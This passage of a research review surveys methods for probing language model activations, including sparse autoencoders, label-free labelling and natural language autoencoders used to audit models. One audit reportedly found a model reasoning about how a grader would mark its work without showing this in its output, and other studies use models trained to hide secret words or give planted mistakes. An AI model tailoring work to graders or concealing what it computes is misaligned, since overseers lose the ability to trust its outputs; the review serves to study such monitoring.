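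With a misaligned readout, the model computes the answer internally, but its output weights point in a direction that doesn't pick it up. This is the closest match to the popular idea of hidden knowledge. The 0.6B model's main problem was a wrong threshold, but it also had a slight misalignment, which accounts for the probe's lead of 0.076.

The threshold also explained most of the effect of changing the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer format, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Adding four worked examples to the 0.6B model's prompt brought the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The margins stayed in much the same order, so the examples seem to have corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than taught it any logic.

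One result doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. With one ordering of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 when the correct answer was "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. The model could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones but attached the letters the wrong way round. Reversing the margin's sign would correct this, but changing the threshold would not.

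To check that the method can return a null result, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not reveal the answer, and a probe that saw only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had hardly computed the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of about 0.12 on these shorter paths is larger than its lead on the logic task, so misalignment may matter more when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

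"Nothing computed" describes only a single run, so other ways of questioning the model might still help. A model that can't follow six moves without writing anything down might be able to if it writes out each position. On the logic task, letting the 0.6B model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above the 81% from moving the threshold and about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The written reasoning probably added computation instead of just revealing an answer the model already had.

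Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common design, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They compared the probe with a classifier that saw only ten features of the answer's text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, under strict marking, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so many of the wrong answers were recognizable from the text alone.

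They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is well supported for their yes-or-no logic task, but it doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question, so moving a threshold can't change it. P(True) is very similar to a logit margin, yet it still ranked the answers worse than the probe did. Short names given as answers to the same question also offer fewer clues such as length and completeness. Recalling obscure facts may leave more hidden knowledge than checking a short proof does.

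### A large gap over a weak baseline

A weak output baseline can also make a gap look larger than it is. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 labelled questions and, for each one, subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the correct answer. They averaged these differences over the questions to get a direction, then chose the new answer whose activations lay farthest along it. This is effectively a simple supervised probe, and logistic regression on the same examples was about equally accurate.

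Across five models, the direction beat the output baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the baseline scored 48% and the direction scored 80%. The gains were 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception.

The output baseline scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens after the question. The prompt never listed the options together, and the score partly measures how natural the wording is. It is especially misleading on TruthfulQA, where popular wrong answers have a high probability as text.

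A stronger baseline would list all the options in the prompt and let the model choose one by letter. Without that comparison, the gain on science questions isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge, because some of it may come from how the researchers read the outputs.

The advantage also disappeared when the direction chose among five answers that a model had generated to trivia questions. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to format, because the generated answers were often longer than those they had used to find the direction. The large gain on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret. A direction learned from science questions gained only 5 to 13 points there, so most of the improvement depended on labels from TruthfulQA itself, and a probe trained on those labels could learn to score popular answers lower.

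### Prompting, reasoning and fine-tuning

Asking a model about a text can help it gather the relevant information before its activations or output are read. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared several methods that use this effect in a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, positive film reviews and wrong answers to difficult factual questions. Asking the model directly and scoring the difference between its Yes and No logits was a strong baseline, but probes could beat it with enough labels. Probes were much better than direct questioning at detecting the model's own wrong answers.

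With few labels, the best method was a prompted probe, which reads the activations after a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" It beat an ordinary probe on the last token of the passage, especially when labels were scarce, so the ordinary probe's score was not a ceiling even for linear probes on the same model. Combining the prompted probe with the logit margin was little better than using the better of the two alone, so the better one already contained nearly all the useful information in the other.

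Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help GPT-4o and tended to worsen its scores on harassment and violence. This is consistent with the results from Villuri and colleagues, where worked examples mainly moved the threshold, which AUROC ignores. Tillman and Mossing warn that they probably underestimated direct questioning, since they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering.

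*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes with prompted models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes, which read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, were about as accurate as prompted versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave the lowest error, although the error bars were wide. If the improvement is real, prompting Flash can identify some attacks that the probe misses when reading Flash's activations. The test data also differed from the training data, so the probe would probably have scored higher if it had been trained on labelled examples from the same distribution as the test data.

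Written reasoning doesn't always match a probe. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) used language models to estimate statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets. A linear regression on the activations, trained on a few dozen examples, was often more accurate than the model's text output, particularly for less common statistics. The paper reports the same for a reasoning model that did a lot of computation before answering. Reasoning can help a model work out whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it may help less with recalling a number. The comparison also favours the regression, because its training labels reveal the statistic's typical range, which the model has to guess.

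Fine-tuning uses labels to change the model's weights, so a fine-tuned model may compute things that the original did not. Maiya and colleagues trained probes and fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on the same number of labels for judging text quality and common sense. The probes beat both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Maiya and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs more labels because it adjusts far more parameters, and they expect it to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

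There are some signs that other methods can match or beat a supervised probe. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, T0, whose training covered most of the test tasks, matched its supervised probe. Tillman and Mossing mention what they call anecdotal evidence that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods for GPT-4o.

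### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input:

z = f(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned, and f sets small values to zero. A second linear map reconstructs the activations from z. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms. An SAE probe is a linear probe trained on z instead of h.

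The SAE reads the same activations as an ordinary probe and can't add information to them, but it could make information easier to extract. Because f is nonlinear, a weighted sum of features can express rules that a weighted sum of activations can't. Researchers also hoped that a probe would need fewer labels if one feature already matched the property of interest.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The main test, which they call a "quiver of arrows", compares two hypothetical researchers. One can use five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, while the other can also use SAE probes. For each dataset, each researcher chooses the method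 with the best validation score, and the comparison uses that method's test score. This prevents SAE probes from winning just because someone tried many of them and reported the one that happened to score best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. SAE probes also didn't help on average when labels were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse when some training labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it responded mainly to the English phrase.

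An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak, because the SAE probe in that study used the largest value of each feature over all the tokens. They tested this explanation by changing what each side could read:

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
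|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

In the last row, the ordinary methods included an attention probe. Adding it removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins, so much of their apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

Tillman and Mossing got better results from SAEs. In GPT-4o, SAE probes that read all the tokens generally beat an ordinary probe on the last token, but the comparison didn't include an attention probe. On film reviews with few labels, the SAE probes did worse, probably because most of the useful information was already at the last token. The SAE probes also transferred poorly from English to other languages.

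Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that logistic regression detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The labels were exact, so errors in the datasets can't explain the gap. Newer SAE designs have so far done little to narrow the gap between SAEs and probes. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older SAEs on another benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

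## Do human labels limit what a probe can find?

Human labels limit what a probe can find in three ways. Some labels are wrong, some questions have no labels because people can't answer them, and some concepts have no labels because nobody has thought of them. Wrong labels can make a probe's score too low or too high, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. Partial remedies for missing labels include training on easier questions and letting the model label its own data, but researchers can check them only where somebody knows the answers.

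### Wrong labels

Suppose a fraction e of the labels in a yes-or-no test set are wrong, and the errors are random. A probe's prediction agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the probe's true accuracy is a:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% errors, a perfect probe has a measured accuracy of 90%, and a probe that is right 95% of the time gets 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. (The same formula holds for AUROC if the classes are balanced and errors are equally common in both.) Anyone who knows the error rate can solve for the true accuracy:

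a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a measured accuracy of 86% and an error rate e of 10%, this gives 95%. If e is 8%, it gives 93%, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of e.

A probe can learn to copy labeling errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of the statements in a dataset are popular misconceptions, and the annotators believed all of them and labeled them true. If the activations indicate which falsehoods people tend to believe, the probe can learn to label those falsehoods true as well.

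| Label errors | Probe | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | Always right | 90% | 100% |
| 10%, random | Right 95% of the time | 86% | 95% |
| 10%, with a pattern | Always right | 90% | 100% |
| 10%, with a pattern | Copies the annotators' errors | 100% | 90% |

The perfect probe scores 90% whether the label errors are random or follow a pattern. Random errors make it look less accurate than it is. When the errors follow a pattern, a worse probe can outscore it by learning to copy the annotators' mistakes. The correction formula then no longer works. If nobody knows how many of the errors a probe has copied, a measured 90% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%.

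Random label errors affect a probe's accuracy and log loss differently. If a statement is true with probability p, 10% random errors change the chance that its label is "true" to 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above 0.5 exactly when p is. A flexible enough probe with enough labels can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But even a perfect predictor has a log loss of 0.47 bits on such labels, so the usual lower bound on information can't rise above 0.53 bits, although the activations may completely determine the true answer.

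Imperfect labels are often good enough. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for grammar without any human judgements of grammaticality. They labelled 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books as grammatical, then made an ungrammatical version of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A language model classified about 94% of a sample of the altered sentences as ungrammatical, so roughly 6% of those labels were wrong. On human-compiled benchmarks, the probe still separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than text probability did. It also worked on languages that were not in the probe's training data. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC on Swedish was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for text probability.

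The best evidence on learnable errors comes from models trained to make them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

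Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on last-layer activations from prompts that mentioned Bob. On the hardest questions, probes trained on Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, close to guessing, while probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.86. Both used the same activations, which contained information about the truth, so the labels determined whether the probe found it. But Bob's mistakes were probably unusually easy to learn because the models had been fine-tuned to produce them. A probe would copy human annotators' mistakes as easily only if the model represented them as clearly.

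### When the reference answers are wrong

Specialists' answers also contain errors, and models are now good enough to expose them. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the corrected solutions all agreed with the model's answers. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

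A larger audit found many more flaws. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine popular benchmarks, including 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They looked at the 98 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong:

| What the physicists found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was flawed | 86 |
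| The model was right but the grader marked it wrong | 4 |
| The model was wrong | 8 |

"Flawed" includes ambiguous questions, so the model wasn't necessarily right on all 86. The audit also skipped the questions where the model's answer was marked correct, so it couldn't catch mistakes that the model and the reference answer shared.

Neither study trained a probe, but a probe trained to predict the original marks on these physics questions might have learned to recognise badly written questions instead of the model's mistakes, because most of the "wrong" labels belonged to flawed questions. As models overtake the people who write the answers, errors in the labels will probably account for a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

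### Questions nobody can answer

If people can label only easy questions, they can train a probe on those and hope it works on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues designed their quirky models mainly to test this. They ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the numbers in an addition problem, and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". They trained probes on easy questions in prompts with Alice, where the model answers correctly, and tested them on hard questions in prompts with Bob, where the model gives Bob's answers.

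The training data doesn't determine what the probe learns to read. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can fit the labels equally well by reading either one. Only a probe that reads the correct answer will still work on Bob's prompts.

The best probes mostly found the correct answer. Logistic regression on contrast pairs had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues compared this with a floor of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions:

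gap recovered = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75

The result ranged from 40% of the gap for science questions to 92% for the sentiment of reviews. It also depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually detected the truth, while those on later layers sometimes detected what the model was about to output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's lead over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. Choosing the layer with the highest supervised score could have led them to a later layer, where the probe transfers less reliably.

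Methods that don't need labels, such as CCS, could in principle have used the hard questions directly. This made them worse:

| Method | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

A probe trained on reliable labels for easy questions beat a label-free probe that had access to the hard ones. However, the quirky models had learned the correct answers to hard questions during fine-tuning, so the knowledge was certainly there to find. The hard questions also had answers that the researchers could look up, which they needed to score the probe.

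A more modest approach is to detect when a model is doing something unusual, which could warn a user not to trust an answer but wouldn't supply a better one. Mallen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose probe outputs lay far from that distribution. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95, and required no examples of Bob's behaviour.

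Another approach is to use the flawed labels anyway and hope that a capable model will learn the right answers despite their errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested this with a weaker model in place of human annotators. The researchers used correct labels to train a model about as capable as GPT-2, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. Their ceiling was GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels, which they described as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model and this ceiling, and nearly 80% with an extra loss that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently across all tasks.

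Probes face the same problem of learnable errors, although this result comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model. GPT-4 may not have clearly represented the mistakes of a much smaller model, which would make them hard to imitate. The OpenAI researchers warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very clearly, so human mistakes could be easier to copy than the weak model's were. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the weak teacher's quality and the training objective. It concludes that the strong model shouldn't train for too long because it will start to fit the teacher's errors.

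### Letting the model write the labels

Wen and colleagues, whose label-free method matched training on correct labels on two benchmarks, remove the annotators altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a model label a dataset itself and then fine-tunes the model on the result. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict each other. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other examples with their labels and record the log-probability it gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labelled correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), a set in which every label is "true" could score well, because its labels are easy to predict.

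Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally if it goes down, to avoid getting stuck early.

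The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels. The task in the last row is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Accuracy (%) | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| More helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
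| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are correct labels except on Alpaca, where each is one crowdworker's judgement. ICM beat these by 2.5 points. Label noise may explain part of this gap, because the test labels came from a majority vote of four people, which should be more reliable than the single judgements used for training. The blog task is a better example of a model doing something that people can't, since human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

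Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were just robust to bad labels. They randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the accuracy of ICM's. The models did substantially worse with these in their prompts than with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task. If ICM's errors fall mostly on examples the model would get wrong anyway, they would do little further damage, whereas random errors contradict answers the model would otherwise get right. The accuracy of a set of labels is evidently not enough to predict how well a model will learn from it.

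ICM can't determine which concept someone wants. Wen and colleagues made a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance, though a few labels would have made the rule obvious.

Later tests of ICM have been mixed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found that it beat both pretrained models and chatbots on moral judgements in three datasets. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same benchmarks. One method has the model label some examples, puts those labels into the prompt for the next round, and removes contradictions after each round. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

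That figure was for about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly ten more points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs teach the model something new rather than just bringing out what it already knows. If so, matching the ceiling from 2,000 correct labels is little evidence that a method would match the ceiling from 30,000. They didn't test ICM at the larger size.

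They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. The rule against contradictions used the true labels, because it required two answers to the same question to have the same predicted label whenever their true labels matched. If one answer was obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of the others. This probably makes the 90.9% somewhat too high. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and nobody could have known when to stop without correct labels.

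Most of these benchmarks are also unusually convenient, with balanced classes and a clear answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built harder tests for several label-free methods and for a probe trained on an easy task, namely whether one number is larger than another. They used a cheaper relative of ICM because ICM itself is slow. The tests had three difficulties that real data is likely to have:

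- Some feature other than truth stood out. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.
- Almost all the training examples were of one kind. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no label-free method separated safe commands from malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The number-comparison probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.
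- Some questions had no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about political opinions as they were about arithmetic.

No method did well on all three, and combining methods helped only partly. These failures are especially worrying because people would use such methods where they have no labels, and so would have no way to notice that a method had found political leaning instead of truth.

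### Concepts nobody thought to label

A supervised probe can only find a property that somebody has already named and labelled, but a model may also use concepts for which people have no name. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play it better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept the directions that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed example positions to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions of the same kind. The sample is small, but no supervised probe could have found these concepts, because nobody could have labelled the positions beforehand.

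For language models, sparse autoencoders also find features without labels, but a person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. A newer approach produces a description in English directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which are language models:

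1. The verbaliser takes an activation vector h and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the vector, giving ĥ.

Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector h and its reconstruction ĥ. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description lets the reconstructor come closer to h, and nobody tells it which concepts to mention. People do influence its style through a first training stage, which was added because training was unstable without it. In that stage, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser and the reconstructor learn from activations paired with summaries of the preceding text, which Claude wrote. Activation Oracles, a related method, are models trained to answer any question about another model's activations.

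Such descriptions can reveal things that nobody would have built a probe for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 during its training. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how a grader would mark its work, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Training a probe for this would have required labelled examples, so somebody would have had to suspect it first.

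Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions contain more than the model can report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the author's age group, the historical period or the author's native language. They then asked again with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations in place of the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions in nearly all of their 32 ways of asking. This could be another case of information that a model holds but doesn't output. But the verbaliser is itself a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have computed part of the answer itself, as a powerful probe can.

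### Are the descriptions faithful?

A fluent description can be false. Researchers can compare a probe's numerical output with a label, but a description can contain a dozen claims, some of which nobody can check. The training objective doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The verbaliser could get a good reward by repeating the text the model had just read, since the reconstructor could use that text to recreate the activations. The description would then leave out how the model had interpreted the text.

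As with probes, a text-only baseline can show how much of a description could have been written from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a conversation's transcript is enough to solve existing benchmarks for methods that describe activations in words, and that the describing model often reports its own knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model it describes. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result, in which natural language autoencoders and several other methods that read activations were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's answer.

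A stricter check keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models fine-tuned to keep a secret word, with a different word for each. Three of them were given the same text, and the same NLA described their activations. At 12% to 25% of token positions, the description included that model's secret word. Since the text was identical, the word must have come from the activations. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible description, although it covers only a single planted fact. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This method recovered the secret word for most of the models, but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment,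 in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

False claims remain a serious problem. Bazzani and Mossing reduced them by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The extra stage applies only to claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, and there is nothing to check claims about reasoning against.

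More training doesn't solve this. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept getting closer, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal the historical period of a book or a plausible method for a mathematics problem. The verbaliser was presumably including other details that were more useful for reconstruction. Descriptions can therefore become less useful to an auditor even as the score on the training objective improves. The researchers noticed this only because they had labels for the periods and the mathematics problems. An NLA can produce descriptions without labels, but people still need labels to check how good those descriptions are.

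## Does a probe trained on true and false statements read what the model believes?

A probe trained on true and false statements learns to predict the labels, so it uses the model's beliefs only as far as they help it do that. Its accuracy can't show how much it relies on them. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as whether the model uses the direction the probe finds, and what the probe outputs when the model seems to believe something false. The results suggest that truth probes pick up something related to belief, mixed with other properties such as how likely a text is.

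### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose a model has a belief about each of 1,000 statements, and 800 of those beliefs are right. A probe that read the beliefs perfectly would score 80% against the true/false labels. A second probe might also have learned that statements that sound like popular myths are usually false, including those the model believes. If it scored 88%, it would look better than the first probe, even though it reads the model's beliefs less accurately.

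The score of 88% also leaves open how well the probe reads beliefs. On a true-or-false question, the probe agrees with the model when both are right or both are wrong. If the probe is right about y of the 200 statements that the model gets wrong, it must be right about 880 − y of the other 800, so:

agreement = (880 − y) + (200 − y) = 1,080 − 2y

The number y can be anywhere from 80 to 200:

| Probe | Right where the model is right (of 800) | Right where the model is wrong (of 200) | Accuracy | Agreement with the model's beliefs |
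|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader of beliefs | 800 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Other probe, best case | 800 | 80 | 88% | 92% |
| Other probe, errors unrelated to the model's | 704 | 176 | 88% | 73% |
| Other probe, worst case | 680 | 200 | 88% | 68% |

Training has the same problem as scoring, because it rewards the probe for following another cue instead of the model's beliefs wherever that cue predicts the label better. Correcting the labels wouldn't help, since every label in this example is correct.

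Researchers often use only statements that the model almost certainly gets right, so that the truth labels also match its beliefs. Marks and Tegmark chose simple claims about numbers, cities and translations for this reason in *The Geometry of Truth*. But on such statements, a probe that reads truth scores as well as one that reads belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they also can't distinguish truth from similar properties, such as being commonly believed. To separate truth from belief, researchers need statements that the model gets wrong and a way to find out what it believes about them without using the probe.

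### What a belief would have to be

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. Economists can infer a person's beliefs from the bets that person accepts. A language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can inspect and edit its activations, so the requirements are about internal representations. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

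| Requirement | What it means | What a probe's test score shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Measures it directly |
| Coherence | It is consistent across negations, rewordings and combinations of statements | Nothing, unless the test includes these |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | Nothing, unless the test covers other subjects |
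| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write | Nothing |

The accuracy requirement applies only to settled questions that the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter must assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy. Accurate beliefs should also help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties coincide with truth on settled questions, including "true and easily verifiable online".

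Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the answer. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence alone is a weak requirement, though, because the facts of a well-constructed fictional world are coherent too. Farquhar and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for CCS. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives:

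consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The proof shows that the number of letters satisfies the CCS losses as well as truth does. It doesn't show that a linear probe could represent this feature or that training would find it.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them for a probe to read. The transfer failures described earlier are evidence against uniformity, at least for simple linear probes. A more sophisticated method might still find a uniform representation, for example by predicting which layer to read for each kind of statement.

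The use requirement is that a belief must affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine editing the activations so that a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the representation is a belief, the model should then give worse advice to someone going out in the rain, such as to take a newspaper. Use is harder to test for a belief than for a grammatical feature, because a belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but it writes different things than an honest model would.

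### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Models often represent information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained some models on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense or whether the subject was singular or plural, and others on tasks that didn't. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy for a property was not correlated with how much BERT relied on that property.

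Two probes for truth can also be equally accurate while pointing in directions that affect the model very differently. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average activations of false statements to those of true ones. To see why they can differ, suppose that truth shifts the activations along (1, 0) and writing style shifts them along (1, 1). Weights of (1, −1) are good for classification because the effects of style cancel out. But adding (1, −1) to the activations is a poor way to change truth alone, because:

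(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

The edit also changes the style. If style is unrelated to truth in the data, the mean-difference direction is (1, 0), so an edit along that direction changes only truth.

In the experiment, Llama-2 read two labelled translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", and then had to label a third TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added a truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, the edit turned an average false statement into an average true one. Let m be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The effect of the edit on false statements is:

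effect = (m after the edit − m for false statements) / (m for true statements − m for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The opposite edit has a matching formula. None of the directions came from translations:

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
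|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

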